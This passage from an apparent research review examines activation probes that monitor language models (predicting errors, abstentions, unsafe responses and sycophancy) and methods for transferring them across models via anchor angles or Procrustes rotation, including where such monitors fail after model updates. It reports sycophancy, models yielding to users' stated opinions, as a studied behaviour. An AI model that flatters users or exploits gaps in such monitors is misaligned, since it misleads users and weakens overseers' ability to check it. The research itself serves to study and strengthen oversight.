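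The abstention signal in Qwen is not a general failure signal. Qwen abstained on none of the 153 obscure questions, though it got 102 of them wrong. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about recent events, so it apparently abstains when a question looks too recent rather than when it is likely to be wrong. Kazei also searched the autoencoder's 32,768 directions for one that predicts made-up answers, and found only directions that track topics and phrasings, such as questions about awards. The search could have missed a signal spread over many directions, since the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the states.

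### Why correctness carried over only in Llama

Kazei also trained probes to predict whether an answer would be correct, counting abstentions as incorrect. Kazei trained each probe on one of ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA and tested it on the other two without adjustment. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the probes were, on average, than always guessing the more common outcome.

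| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets | Share kept | Transfers that beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | −54% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | −14% | 3 of 6 |

Gemma's collapse comes from two transfers to PopQA, where its probes were 38 and 47 percent accurate, while always guessing "incorrect" would be 80 percent accurate. Badly placed thresholds could explain this. Assuming scores form bell curves, a probe with a respectable AUROC of 0.80 would be only 38 percent accurate on PopQA if its threshold labeled 76 percent of the failures as correct. Gemma's other four transfers beat guessing by 8.3 points on average, so its probes may have kept more ranking ability than the summary suggests.

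Two of Llama's six transfers were tests on ConfabQA, with accuracies of 94.0 and 93.8 percent. These two can't show that a correctness signal carried over, because Llama abstains so often on ConfabQA that a perfect predictor of abstention, with no information about mistakes, would also be right about 94 percent of the time. Without them, the transferred probes beat guessing by about 10.6 points, compared with 16.3 for probes trained on the same dataset. That is 65 percent of the same-dataset gain, down from 81 percent with all six transfers but still far more than in the other two models.

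Abstentions could have helped with the remaining transfers too, since Llama abstained on 63 percent of PopQA questions and 31 percent of TriviaQA questions. Kazei tested their effect within each dataset by dropping them and retraining. Llama's margin over the prompt-only classifiers fell only from 24.9 to 20.8 points on PopQA and from 21.3 to 17.7 on TriviaQA, so Llama's hidden states contain information about which attempted answers will be right. Repeating the transfer tests without abstentions would show how much of that information carries over.

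Kazei attributes the difference between the models to post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. According to Meta's report on Llama 3, developers identified questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. To decline the right questions, a model needs some internal sign of which answers it would get wrong, so this training may create or strengthen one. That would fit the work of Kadavath and colleagues and Park and colleagues, who taught models to assess themselves and found that the skill carried over to new tasks.

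Model size is an unlikely alternative explanation. Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model, but its correctness margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points, close to the smaller Qwen's 4.4. But the Llama and Qwen families differ in many other ways, including their training data, and one model with the extra stage isn't enough evidence that the stage is responsible. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one base model, only one of them with the extra stage, and comparing how well their probes transfer.

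## Moving a probe to another model through shared reference examples

A developer who switches to a new model usually has to train new probes, which means collecting and grading the new model's answers. Reusing the old probes would save that work, but copying their weights fails. A probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, so it doesn't fit a model whose states are longer or shorter. Even when the states are the same length, the numbers mean different things. Each model starts training from different random weights, so the 500th number, say, needn't hold the same information in both.

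### Why a copied probe fails

Suppose models A and B each have hidden states made up of two numbers. In model A, the average state is (3, 1) before right answers and (1, 1) before wrong ones. A difference-of-means probe points along (2, 0), so only the first number affects its score.

Model B has the same information, but its states are rotated by 90 degrees, so each state $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. Its averages are (−1, 3) before right answers and (−1, 1) before wrong ones. The first number now has the same average in both cases, so A's probe falls to chance on B. A probe trained on B would use the second number and do as well as A's probe does on A. If the states were rotated by 180 degrees instead, A's probe would do worse than chance, because it would rank right answers below wrong ones.

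In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a copied probe should usually score near 0.5. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state. Probes copied between them had an average AUROC of 0.480 on multiple-choice trivia tasks, with individual results from 0.196 to 0.695. When the researchers instead described each state by its angles to a set of shared examples, the average AUROC for the same two models rose to 0.940.

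### Angles to shared anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced the method in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). Both models process the same reference examples, called anchors, and the researchers describe any other state by its position relative to the anchors' states.

Suppose a question's state in model A points at 30 degrees, and the states of two anchors point at 0 and 90 degrees. The question's angles to the anchors are 30 and 60 degrees. In model B, all three states are rotated by 90 degrees, so the question is at 120 degrees and the anchors are at 90 and 180. Its angles to the anchors are still 30 and 60 degrees, so a probe trained on these angles in model A gets the same input in model B.

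Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the hidden state for example $x$ at layer $\ell$, and let $a_1,\dots,a_k$ be the anchors. Bakker and Louizos replace the hidden state with

$$r_\ell(x)=\big[s(h_\ell(x),h_\ell(a_1)),\dots,s(h_\ell(x),h_\ell(a_k))\big],\qquad s(u,v)=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The new description has one number per anchor, so it has the same length for both models even if their hidden states differ in length. The target model only has to process the anchors once, and nobody has to label its answers.

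Angles don't change when a model's states are all rotated, reflected or rescaled together, but they do when the states all shift by the same amount. If the state and anchors in the example have length 1, adding 1 to every first coordinate changes the angles from 30 and 60 degrees to 15 and 30. Moschella and colleagues point out that networks often include steps that center their internal states, which would limit such shifts.

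They also assume that separately trained networks preserve angles. As evidence, they compared two published collections of English word vectors built from different text. The two raw vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01. When they described each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words, the average rose to 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other collection was usually the word itself. Word vectors are much simpler than a language model's states, so this result makes the method plausible but doesn't show that it works for probes.

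Models also differ in their number of layers, which makes it unclear which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. Bakker and Louizos avoid the choice by joining the states from all $L$ layers into one long vector before they compute the angles:

$$g(x)=\big[h_0(x),\dots,h_{L-1}(x)\big],\qquad R(x)=\big[s(g(x),g(a_1)),\dots,s(g(x),g(a_k))\big].$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, this turns 131,072 numbers into a few hundred angles. Layers with longer vectors have more influence on the result. Suppose the vectors for a question and an anchor are perpendicular with length 1 at one layer, and identical with length 10 at another. The cosine between the joined vectors is 100/101, or about 0.99, so the first layer has almost no effect. Alpman and Altun found that rescaling every layer to the same length raised the median AUROC of transferred probes on four tasks from 0.712 to 0.735. Rotating one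 model's states onto the other's did better still, beating the unscaled version by 0.108 with logistic regression.

### Four different labels

Bakker and Louizos trained probes for four kinds of prediction, and only some of them concern what a model is about to do.

| Task | What the probe reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Output Prediction | The last prompt token | Which option the model will pick |
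| GT Prediction | The last prompt token | Which option is correct |
| Guard Distillation | The tokens of a finished response | Whether another model, Llama Guard 3, labels the response unsafe |
| Online MATH | The first 128 tokens of a solution | Whether the finished solution will be correct |

Output Prediction is the only one that predicts the model's own behavior before it answers, and it doesn't predict whether the answer is correct. It is also easy, because the prompt calls for a single-letter reply and the answer is nearly fixed by the last prompt token.

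"GT" stands for ground truth, the option that the answer key marks as correct. It is a prompt-property label rather than a behavior label. If the correct option is B, the label is B even when the model picks A. In principle, an operator could compare the outputs of the two trivia probes and expect an error when they disagree, but Bakker and Louizos don't report testing this.

The safety probes are answer-reading probes. The math probes do predict the model's own success, but only after it has begun to write.

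For trivia and safety, the researchers used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral-7B. Several of these solved too few problems on MATH, so for math they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The trivia questions came from TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU, and the safety prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The researchers drew 300 anchors for trivia and math and 600 for safety, all from the source training data.

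Each model served in turn as the target. The researchers chose a source probe by testing the available probes on the other source models, without using labels from the target. The table gives average AUROCs, and the trivia results are for two-option questions.

| Task and dataset | Native probe on hidden states | Native probe on angles | Transferred probe on angles | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
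| Model's choice, TruthfulQA | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 97% |
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

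On MATH, the transferred probe scores 0.280 above 0.5 and the native anchored probe scores 0.318 above it, so retention is 88 percent. The transferred probe also matches an ordinary native probe on hidden states, which a developer would otherwise have trained. This is a good result, and the most relevant one for predicting mistakes. But it doesn't show that the probe detects anything specific to the target model, because one model's hidden states predict another model's success on MATH about as well as that model's own states do.

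Bakker and Louizos conclude in their summary that transferred probes keep at least 85 percent of the native margin. That figure is an average over the datasets within each kind of task, and on TruthfulQA the probes kept only 59 percent. The losses are also larger when probes are compared at a fixed rate of false alarms. On BeaverTails, with 10 percent of safe responses flagged, native anchored probes caught 82 percent of the unsafe responses, while transferred probes caught 64 percent.

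The researchers also tested whether different models arrange the same examples in similar ways. They gave a matching program two tables of distances between the 600 safety anchors, one table per model, with the anchors in the second table shuffled. From the distances alone, the program matched 20.7 percent of the anchors correctly, against 0.16 percent for random matching. Probes transferred with these partly wrong matches had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.832 for the true matches and 0.548 for random ones. This is strong evidence of shared structure, but much of that structure may be specific to model families. On Toxic-chat, the program matched 46.8 percent of anchors between models of the same family and 5.3 percent between models of different families.

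### Weak targets and unfamiliar models

The poor average on TruthfulQA comes mainly from Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on this model, although its native probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions, at 55.8 percent, where guessing would give about 50.

Llama models of different sizes show the same pattern on a larger set of MMLU questions. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the correct option, with native probes on the diagonal.

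| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Llama 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Llama 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe trained on the 1B model does much better on the 70B model than on the 1B model itself. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the small model's features remain useful in larger models, while probes trained on large models rely on distinctions that the small model lacks or represents differently.

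Given the label, a simpler explanation is that a transferred probe may mostly detect which option the target model favors. Such a probe would pick the correct option whenever the model does. On questions with two equally common answers, a yes-or-no signal of the model's choice would have an AUROC about equal to the model's accuracy, which is 0.96 for a model that gets 96 percent right and 0.56 for one that gets 56 percent right. A graded signal could do somewhat better, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

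The trivia results fit this explanation well. The six models averaged 96 percent accuracy on SciQ, 87 percent on MMLU and 69 percent on TruthfulQA, and the transferred probes scored 0.993, 0.962 and 0.731. Across 36 combinations of target model and dataset, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the average score of the probes transferred to it. If the explanation is right, these probes would be little use for catching mistakes, because they would usually pick the wrong option whenever the model does. Scoring them only on questions that the target answered incorrectly would show whether the explanation is right.

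Transferred math probes had an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the original pools. Weakness can't explain this failure, because a native anchored probe reached 0.787. The information was present, but the rule learned from the other models didn't capture it. GPT-OSS was the only model in the math tests that uses just some of its parts for each token, a design called mixture of experts, and the researchers mention this as a possible cause. Another possible cause is that its first 128 tokens contain a different kind of text, since GPT-OSS reasons before it writes its final response, while the source models usually begin the solution at once.

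The failure was specific to math. Probes for the correct option averaged 0.944 on GPT-OSS across the trivia datasets. The safety results on new models were mixed. On Toxic-chat, the AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS. On BeaverTails, GPT-OSS scored 0.575, but this is very uncertain because only 1.5 percent of its responses were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200.

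Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.829, while one moved the other way scored 0.429. Bakker and Louizos tried several measures of how similarly two models arrange the anchors, but none reliably predicted which transfers would work. An operator would therefore need some labeled examples from the new model to check whether a transfer had worked, which removes part of the method's advantage.

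### Changing the model and the dataset together

An operator who adopts a new model may also want to use it on new kinds of questions. Bakker and Louizos tested this combination by training and choosing probes on one dataset, keeping that dataset's anchors, and applying the probes to another dataset and another model. The table separates the effect of the new dataset from the effect of the new model. In the TruthfulQA and SciQ rows, the probes predict the correct option.

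| Change of dataset | Same model, hidden states | Same model, angles | New model, angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH to GSM8K | 0.630 | 0.753 | 0.705 |
| TruthfulQA to SciQ | 0.749 | 0.880 | 0.826 |
| SciQ to TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.740 | 0.743 |
| BeaverTails to Toxic-chat | 0.727 | 0.702 | 0.651 |
| Toxic-chat to BeaverTails | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.796 |

When trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, an anchored probe moved to a new model did better than an ordinary probe used on its original model. This may be simply because the anchored probe has 300 inputs instead of thousands. Jafar and colleagues' medical probes also transferred better with 250 randomly chosen numbers as inputs. An ordinary probe limited to 300 inputs would be a fairer comparison.

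The math result also covers only a small change of task, from competition problems to grade-school word problems. Bakker and Louizos didn't move probes between trivia and math, where probes have often failed even within a single model. Using angles to anchors corrects for differences in coordinates, but it can't create a signal that the two tasks don't share.

Safety probes' performance dropped most when they were moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat. Toxic-chat consists of real conversations, and their states were farther from the nearest BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails states were from the nearest Toxic-chat anchor. Adding unlabeled anchors from the target dataset did not consistently raise AUROC, so poor anchor coverage explains at most part of the drop.

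### Probes after a model update

A probe is easier to move to an updated version of the same model than to an unrelated model, because the updated version starts from the old model's weights and largely keeps its coordinates. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how long unchanged probes keep working as a model is updated. The probes read the last prompt token at six layers in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

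Some updates only quantized the model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. In the table, each combination of model, label, update, layer and training sample is one case.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cases that lost 0.05 or more | Cases that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
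| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Losses depended strongly on what the probe detected. Across all types of update, 57 percent of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for a label that Duan calls "refusal-compliance". Despite its name, that label records whether an XSTest prompt is safe, not whether the model refuses it.

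The percentages are less precise than they look because the hundreds of cases come from only four fine-tuning runs on each of two models. They are weak evidence of what another fine-tuning run would do. One of the four runs trained the model to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain why the probes for personal information did so badly.

Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC, so the information usually survived the update. Duan also fitted a map from the new model's states back to the old model's, using unlabeled prompts that both had processed. The map repaired all 111 cases that needed it, meaning that in each case it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

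Tsatsos found much smaller losses from seemingly larger updates, which turned base models into chat models or reasoning models. The reasoning models were trained on about 800,000 samples selected with the help of a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of copied probes on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

Geometry explains why a moderate turn does little damage. If each class's activations form a round cloud, a turn of 30 degrees keeps 87 percent (cos 30°) of the separation along the probe's direction, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would still score about 0.92. A turn of 90 degrees would leave no separation. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, the source of the most stable of Duan's four labels.

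Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest, on two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary probes lost an average of 0.048 to 0.098 in AUROC, while anchored probes that joined six layers lost 0.001 to 0.042. The researchers compared the new model's states with anchor states kept from the old model, so the angles would change if an update rotated all the states. The smaller losses therefore can't simply be credited to the angles. Recomputing the anchors with the new model would restore the protection against rotation, but it gave mixed results and sometimes increased the losses.

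Joining several layers may matter more than the anchors. In the larger Qwen model, anchored probes on single layers lost more than ordinary probes did, up to 0.130 compared with 0.081. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers, which would show how much the anchors add.

These update tests all use labels that describe the prompt, so they don't show how well a probe that predicts mistakes would work after an update that changes which questions the model gets wrong. A probe's threshold can also fail after an update, even when its AUROC barely changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested probes that detect harmful prompts on 16 updates of public models. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but after one update, a threshold that had flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts flagged 15 percent.

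## Moving a probe to another model by aligning activations

A developer can also convert the probe itself by working out how one model's coordinates correspond to the other's. The developer runs both models on the same unlabeled sentences and uses a standard calculation to find the rotation that best lines up their hidden states. Applying that rotation to the old probe's weights gives a probe for the new model. Unlike a probe on angles to anchors, the converted probe works directly on the new model's hidden state, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary probe.

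### Finding the rotation

Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) gives the solution in steps and uses it to align different languages within one model. Let $A$ and $B$ be tables of the two models' hidden states, with one row per sentence.

1. Subtract each model's average state from its rows, so that both sets of states are centered on zero.
2. Define the best match as the matrix $R$ that minimizes $\lVert AR-B\rVert_F$, the overall distance between the converted states and the real ones, subject to $R^\top R=I$. This condition allows rotations and reflections but no stretching.
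3. Compute $M=A^\top B$ and factor it by singular value decomposition into $M=U\Sigma V^\top$. Here $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of stretches.
4. Drop the stretches, which leaves $R=UV^\top$.

To see why this works, expand the squared distance:

$$\lVert AR-B\rVert_F^2=\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M).$$

Only the last term depends on $R$, so the best $R$ makes $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M)$ as large as possible. That trace equals $\sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii}$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the stretches and $Z=V^\top R^\top U$. No entry of a rotation can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives $R=UV^\top$.

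Take two models whose states differ by a 90-degree rotation. Suppose four sentences have the states (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in model A, and therefore (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in model B. Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&8\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dropping the 8 and the 2 leaves the last matrix, which turns a probe with weights (2, 0) into one with weights (0, 2). The new probe uses the second number, as a probe for model B should.

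A rotation could plausibly map one model's hidden states to another's. *Features of SAEs are universal* compares small models trained from different random starting points and reports that their hidden states differ by what looks like a random rotation. A tool fitted to one model's states failed on another's until a single Procrustes rotation aligned them. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, study when such a rotation exists and give a condition based on the dot products between pairs of vectors in each set. Models from different companies may not meet this condition. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved features between small and large models using affine maps, which can also stretch and shift the states.

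*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that Procrustes also requires both models' vectors to have the same number of dimensions. Alpman and Altun avoid this requirement with a non-square matrix, which preserves distances only within the part of the space that the sentences cover. After centering, 600 sentences cover at most 599 dimensions, and any part of the probe outside those dimensions is lost.

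### Six models and thirty moves

Alpman and Altun tested the method on six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two each from the Qwen and Gemma families, plus Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model served as both source and target for every other, which gives 30 ordered pairs. They fitted each rotation on 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. They took the hidden state at the last prompt token, from the layer 60 percent of the way through each model.

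The table gives the median AUROC of difference-of-means probes. It covers the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models, because the sycophancy test used only those.

| What the probe predicts | Dataset | Moved probe | Native probe | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is harmful | hh-rlhf | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% |
| Whether a request is unsafe | XSTest | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% |
| Whether a math problem is hard | MATH-500 | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% |
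| Whether a supplied answer is true | TruthfulQA | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% |
| Whether the model gives in to the user's opinion | Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.781 | 74% |

The sycophancy row gives averages instead of medians. On the first four tasks, retention was similar for the 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo, at 87 to 99 percent.

The first three labels are prompt-property labels. The TruthfulQA probes are answer-reading probes, since the text already contains an answer, and their labels don't depend on the model either. Only sycophancy is a behavior label, and it had the lowest retention. Logistic regression did much worse on it, falling from 0.822 to 0.624, a retention of 39 percent.

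The MATH-500 result isn't evidence that a failure predictor can move between models, because the label records whether a problem is hard or easy, not whether the model solves it. Difficulty helps predict mistakes, as it did in David's test, but an operator can't use a difficulty probe to find out which hard problems a new model has learned to solve. The test set also has only 54 problems of each kind. Although the researchers matched the hard and easy problems by length, a classifier that used only length still scored 0.60 to 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5.

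Fixed labels make transfer easier in other settings too. *HalluWord* (2026) describes hallucination detectors moved among six models that process images as well as text, with an average F1 of about 85 percent across 30 moves. These were answer-reading probes, and every model processed the same supplied answers with the same labels, so the test gives little evidence about predicting each model's own mistakes.

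### Why the sycophancy probe lost accuracy

For the sycophancy test, Alpman and Altun recorded whether each model changed its answer to match an opinion stated by the user. A moved probe can fail at this for two reasons. The new model may give in on different prompts, or the rotation may fail to carry the probe's direction across. The researchers separated the two by scoring each probe in three ways:

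- They applied the source model's probe to its own hidden states and compared the scores with the source model's behavior.
- They kept those scores but compared them with the target model's behavior. Any drop comes from differences in behavior.
- They moved the probe to the target's hidden states and compared its scores with the target's behavior. Any further drop comes from the move.

The native probe's average equals the first score, because every model serves equally often as source and target.

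| Prompts | Probe | Source states, source behavior | Source states, target behavior | Moved probe | Loss from behavior | Loss from the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Difference of means | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 31% | 69% |
| All 300 | Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 64% | 36% |
| Shared counter-bias | Difference of means | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 98% | 2% |
| Shared counter-bias | Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 51% | 49% |

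The shared counter-bias prompts are apparently those where the user's opinion conflicts with the answer that both models would otherwise give. Both models can give in to the user only on such prompts. The two models behaved alike on 70 percent of them, compared with about 59 percent expected by chance, given how often they gave in. Cohen's κ expresses agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance, which is 11/41 here, or about 0.26. On all 300 prompts, agreement was 78 percent and κ was 0.53.

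For the full set, it is uncertain how much of the loss comes from the move and how much comes from behavior. For the difference-of-means probe, the 95 percent interval for the loss from the move is 0.001 to 0.101, and the interval for the loss from behavior includes zero. The prompts cover only 32 claims.

On the shared prompts, the difference-of-means probe lost almost nothing in the move, and Alpman and Altun attribute nearly all of its loss to disagreement between the models. But disagreement doesn't have to lower a moved probe's score. If the direction represented each model's own inclination to give in, the moved probe would detect the target's inclination and could score higher than the old probe, which had no access to the target. It scored 0.798, against 0.800 for the old probe. A gain from using the target's states might have canceled a loss from an imperfect rotation, but the simpler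 explanation is that the probe detects which prompts tend to sway both models.

A short calculation supports that explanation. If two models give in equally often, a perfect yes-or-no record of what one did predicts what the other will do with an AUROC of $(1+\kappa)/2$, which is only 0.63 for a κ of 0.26. The source model's probe scored 0.80 on the target's behavior, so its scores must reflect something more general than the source model's own choices, as the question-based view would predict. A better rotation alone would therefore probably not fix the problem.

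### Why a closer fit can make a worse map

Alpman and Altun compared six methods over all 30 pairs. As expected, methods that can stretch or bend the space as well as rotate it matched the two models' states more closely than a rotation alone. Fit is the cosine similarity between converted and real states on sentences left out of the fitting, and AUROC is the typical score of moved difference-of-means probes across the first four tasks.

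| Map | Fit | AUROC of moved probes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Procrustes) | 0.60 | 0.878 |
| Rotation after equalizing variances | 0.68 | 0.851 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.846 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.812 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.827 |

Every alternative to rotation fitted the sentences better, but the probes it moved performed worse. A shortage of sentences doesn't explain this. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the states, compared with 41 percent for a rotation with one overall scale factor, but the probes moved by rotation still had a higher AUROC (0.891 compared with 0.870).

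This happens because these maps are fitted to reproduce activations on ordinary sentences, while a probe may depend on directions that hardly vary in those sentences. Suppose that on ordinary sentences, the first number in model A's activations has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Model B has the same two numbers, but each also includes unrelated variation with a variance of 4. The regression that best predicts A's numbers from B's multiplies the first by 100/104, or 0.96, and the second by 1/5. The second shrinks more because most of its variation in B is unrelated to A. A probe with weights (3, 4) becomes (2.9, 0.8), which turns it by about 38 degrees and makes it depend mostly on the first number. A rotation would not have changed either weight.

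The real states have a similar imbalance. When Alpman and Altun ranked directions by how much the states for the neutral sentences varied along them, the top quarter contained 97 percent of the variation. But the other three quarters contained 20 percent of the native TruthfulQA probe's squared weights and 40 percent of the native MATH-500 probe's. Ridge regression shrank the bottom quarter about seven times as much as the top. With 20,000 sentences, the rotated probes had an average cosine of 0.43 with the native ones, compared with 0.09 for probes moved by ridge regression.

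*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained on different languages. Affine maps and neural networks reproduced the target states with less error than a rotation did, but the rotation was better at matching each sentence to its translation.

Rotation may not always have an advantage, though. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved truthfulness and sentiment probes among three models and found that rotation and ridge regression did about equally well in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, which moved sentiment probes into Gemma 3 12B, rotation did much worse. Its retention was 57 and 76 percent, compared with 86 and 91 percent for ridge regression. Several differences could explain the conflict, including that their probes were not difference-of-means probes and that they fitted their maps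 on 12,800 texts.

### Why the simplest probe moves best

Difference-of-means probes usually moved better than logistic regression, even when Alpman and Altun tuned the logistic regression on the source model. To find out why, they built a series of probes between the two extremes:

$$w(\gamma)=\big[(1-\gamma)\,\Sigma_W+\gamma\,s\,I\big]^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average states of the two classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the states within each class, and $s$ is the average variance per dimension. At $\gamma=1$, the formula gives the difference-of-means direction. Near $\gamma=0$, it divides by the variance, so a direction with a variance of 0.01 gets 100 times the weight of an equally separated direction with a variance of 1. Logistic regression makes a similar adjustment. This usually helps on the source model because low-variance directions can separate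 the classes cleanly.

Low-variance directions transfer less well between models. Across all 30 pairs, the directions with the most variance matched best. Low-variance directions are also hard to estimate. Two probes trained on separate halves of the same data had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.18 at $\gamma=0.3$, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for difference of means.

On TruthfulQA, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 1 lowered the native AUROC from 0.932 to 0.873 but raised the moved probe's AUROC from 0.813 to 0.824. Tuning a probe for accuracy on the source model can therefore make it worse on the target model. Tuning hurt the moved probe most on MATH-500, where tuned logistic regression scored 0.705 after the move, compared with 0.776 for difference of means.

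More source data didn't close this gap on any of the four tasks, although Alpman and Altun had predicted it would. At $\gamma=0.1$ on TruthfulQA, going from 30 to 300 training examples raised the native score from 0.826 to 0.889 but lowered the moved score from 0.719 to 0.625. With more data, the probe apparently learned the source model's peculiarities more precisely.

Difference-of-means probes don't always do better. On a test of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), a logistic regression probe scored 0.835 after being moved, and a difference-of-means probe scored 0.781. Sadeghi and Becker found that in Gemma 3 12B, difference of means scored only 0.596 on truthfulness even without being moved, while a probe that partly adjusted for variance scored 0.968. A developer should check that a difference-of-means probe works on the source model before moving it.

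### What the move saves

Alpman and Altun also ran Bakker and Louizos's method, using the same 600 sentences as anchors. With difference-of-means probes, rotation raised AUROC by 0.190 across the four tasks. At a threshold that flagged about 5 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, the rotated probes caught 81 percent of the unsafe ones, compared with 41 percent for the anchor-based probes and 86 percent for native probes.

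This comparison probably understates how well anchors can work. Bakker and Louizos drew their anchors from the task's own training data, but these came from unrelated reading passages, and a harmful request's angles to such passages may carry little information about it. Rotation improved from 0.806 to 0.857 on TruthfulQA with unlabeled sentences from the task's own domain, but the researchers don't report the same test for the anchor-based probes. In an earlier single-layer comparison using logistic regression with fixed settings, anchors beat rotation on MATH-500, 0.799 to 0.744.

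Another way to judge a moved probe is to count the labeled examples needed to train an equally good probe directly on the new model. That number was at most 4 on XSTest, 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. These are rough estimates, since a second run gave 6, 28, 13 and 53. Averaging probes moved from several model families raised the number to more than 64 on hh-rlhf and MATH-500, which one person could still label in an afternoon.

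A developer who still has the original labeled prompts can run the new model on them and train a native prompt-property probe instead of moving the old one, because the labels are also correct for the new model. Alpman and Altun recommend this, and suggest moving a probe mainly when the original data is private or deleted. Training a native behavior probe takes more work, because someone has to grade the new model's answers. A reliable way to move probes would therefore save the most work for behavior probes, but the sycophancy results suggest that moving works worst for them.

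### Questions a model cannot answer

Sadeghi and Becker report a more encouraging result for a behavior label. They gave 4,000 trivia questions from PopQA to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". Each model answered each question once without random sampling and five times with it. They labeled a question "unknown" for a model if none of its six answers was correct, and trained a pre-generation probe for each model to predict that label. They then moved each probe to the other two models using ridge regression fitted on neutral text.

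| Source and target | Moved probe (AUROC) | Native probe (AUROC) | Retention | Agreement on labels (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.910 | 0.945 | 92% | 0.56 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.897 | 0.933 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.870 | 0.915 | 89% | 0.56 |
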